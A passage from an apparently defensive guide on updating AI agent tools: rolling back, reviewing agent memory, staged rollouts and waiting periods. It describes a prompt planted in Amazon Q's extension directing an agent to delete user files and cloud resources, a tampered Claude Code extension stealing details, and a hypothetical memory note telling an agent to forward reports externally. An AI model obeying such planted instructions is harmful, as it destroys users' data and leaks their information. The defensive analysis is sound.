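Suppose the issue tracker update that changed priorities from words to numbers was live for two days, and in that time the agent filed 30 urgent bugs as low priority. Rolling back restores the old tool, but the 30 bugs still have the wrong priority, and nobody is working on them. Someone has to find and correct them, which is much quicker if the log records which version handled each call.

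Restoring a backup of the tracker from before the update would also fix the priorities, but it would delete two days of everyone else's work. It makes more sense to correct individual records where the log allows it and keep the backup for widespread damage. A tool can't reverse some changes. It can't take back an email, and it can recover a mistaken payment only if the recipient returns it.

Cleaning every machine doesn't recover the details that the tampered extension sent to the attacker, including user names and the names of environment variables. The company can make any stolen passwords and keys useless by replacing them. It can't do this with a customer list or source code, so it has to work out who is affected and tell them.

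The notes that many agents save between sessions are easier to overlook. After two days with the new tracker, an agent might have noted that "4" means urgent. The old version will reject "4", and the agent will waste calls until somebody deletes the note. A malicious tool could leave a more harmful note, such as an instruction to send a copy of every report to an outside address. A clean-up script written for the tool's package won't look for that note, because it isn't in the package. It is safer to save a copy of the agent's memory before each update and, after a rollback, to review whatever the agent has added since. Discarding all the additions is simpler but loses the useful notes.

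Other people and agents may also have acted on bad output. A manager who saw no urgent bugs on Tuesday may have sent the team home.

### Staged rollout

All of these repairs are smaller if fewer people received the update. A staged rollout might go from 1% of users to 10% and then to everyone, with the company checking the rollback triggers at each step.

Larger and longer stages can reveal more faults. Suppose each user has a 2% chance per day of encountering a particular fault. In a company with 1,000 users, a first stage of ten people has an 18% chance of encountering it within a day (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and a 45% chance within three days. A second stage of 100 people has an 87% chance within a day. The first stage catches gross failures, but rarer ones need the second. Both stages reveal little if the company rushes through them in an afternoon.

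IT administrators often volunteer to test updates first. They are good at reporting faults, but their machines can reach the firewall and everybody's accounts, so a malicious update could do the most damage there. A mixed group of ordinary users with limited rights is safer and covers more kinds of work.

Each stage of a rollout also needs monitoring. Nobody in the first group of ten would have complained about the tampered extension, because Claude Code kept working. If their machines had recorded new start-up entries and network destinations, the company could have detected the infections and kept the extension from the other 990 people. Without those records, it would have seen no sign of trouble for three days and extended the rollout.

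Every stage must also receive the saved copy of the tested file, not a fresh download from the marketplace.

### Amazon Q: a payload that failed

In July 2025 an attacker modified the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, by adding a prompt directing an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, shipped the prompt to users in version 1.84.0. According to the AWS security bulletin, a syntax error prevented the code from running, and it changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS replaced the credentials involved, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

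A tester who ran 1.84.0 and checked only the results would have approved it, because the tasks succeeded and the files and cloud resources were still there.

A closer look at the run might have helped, depending on where the error was. A syntax error in the extension's main file would have stopped the whole extension from loading, and users would have noticed. The error was more likely in something the extension passed on, such as a command for another program. In that case, a log of started programs might have shown one that no task called for and that failed immediately. A failed attempt should count against an update as heavily as a successful one. The next version may correct the error, or the attempt may have failed only because the test machine lacked a program that the developers' machines have.

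Reading the changes would have been more reliable, because a paragraph of plain English about deleting everything stands out in a program whether or not the code around it works.

Cursor's copy of the extension did not match the publisher's, so a tester could have detected the tampering by comparing it with the same version from Open VSX. That check would not have worked for the Amazon Q extension, because AWS had published the bad version itself and all official copies were identical. A tester could have found the instruction only by comparing that version with the previous one.

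### Waiting before adoption

The incidents described so far give an idea of how long a company would have had to wait to avoid a bad release:

| Bad version | Time until removal or public warning | One-day wait | Seven-day wait | Thirty-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| litellm package | 46 minutes | Enough | Enough | Enough |
| Tampered Claude Code extension | 11 hours | Enough, if counted from the file | Enough, if counted from the file | Enough, if counted from the file |
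| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | 8 days | Too short | Too short | Enough |
| Copied Paperclip skills | 22 days | Too short | Too short | Enough |

Waiting a day therefore helps a good deal, and waiting another six days adds nothing in these four cases. The sample is small, and it makes waiting look better than it is, because the table can't include attacks that nobody has discovered yet.

The condition in the second row is easy to get wrong because tools that enforce a wait usually count from the version's date. Version 2.1.312 already had a successor on 29 October, so it may have been old enough to pass such a rule when the attacker replaced the file. The wait should start when the company first sees a file with that exact hash.

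Waiting before installing updates delays repairs as well as attacks. Exempting urgent security fixes from the wait is risky, because attackers who read the policy can label a malicious release as an urgent fix. Urgent updates should therefore get a shorter test instead of skipping testing altogether. Half an hour of testing in isolation, with the lists of hosts and start-up entries compared, would have been more than enough to catch the tampered extension.

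A rule that delays updates also needs an exception for when a version is withdrawn. A company that already had Amazon Q 1.84.0 and strictly waited seven days before installing any new version would have kept the planted instruction for another week before replacing it with 1.85.0.

Another objection is that waiting to install an update helps only if others install it sooner and find its faults. If every company waited a week, ordinary faults would surface a week later and nobody would be better off. This is only partly true for malicious code, because security companies scan new releases without using them, and a wait gives them time. But they can scan only the files they can see. A service that watched Open VSX on 29 October would have seen only the genuine extension, since the altered copies existed only in Cursor's cache. People and monitoring software noticed those copies where they had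 been delivered. If an attacker served a bad copy to a single company, waiting wouldn't help that company, because nobody else would have the copy and be able to detect it first.

A company can partly answer this objection by running its own tests during the waiting period, on the file and operating systems its staff will use. If it finds a problem and reports it, it also shortens the wait for everyone else.
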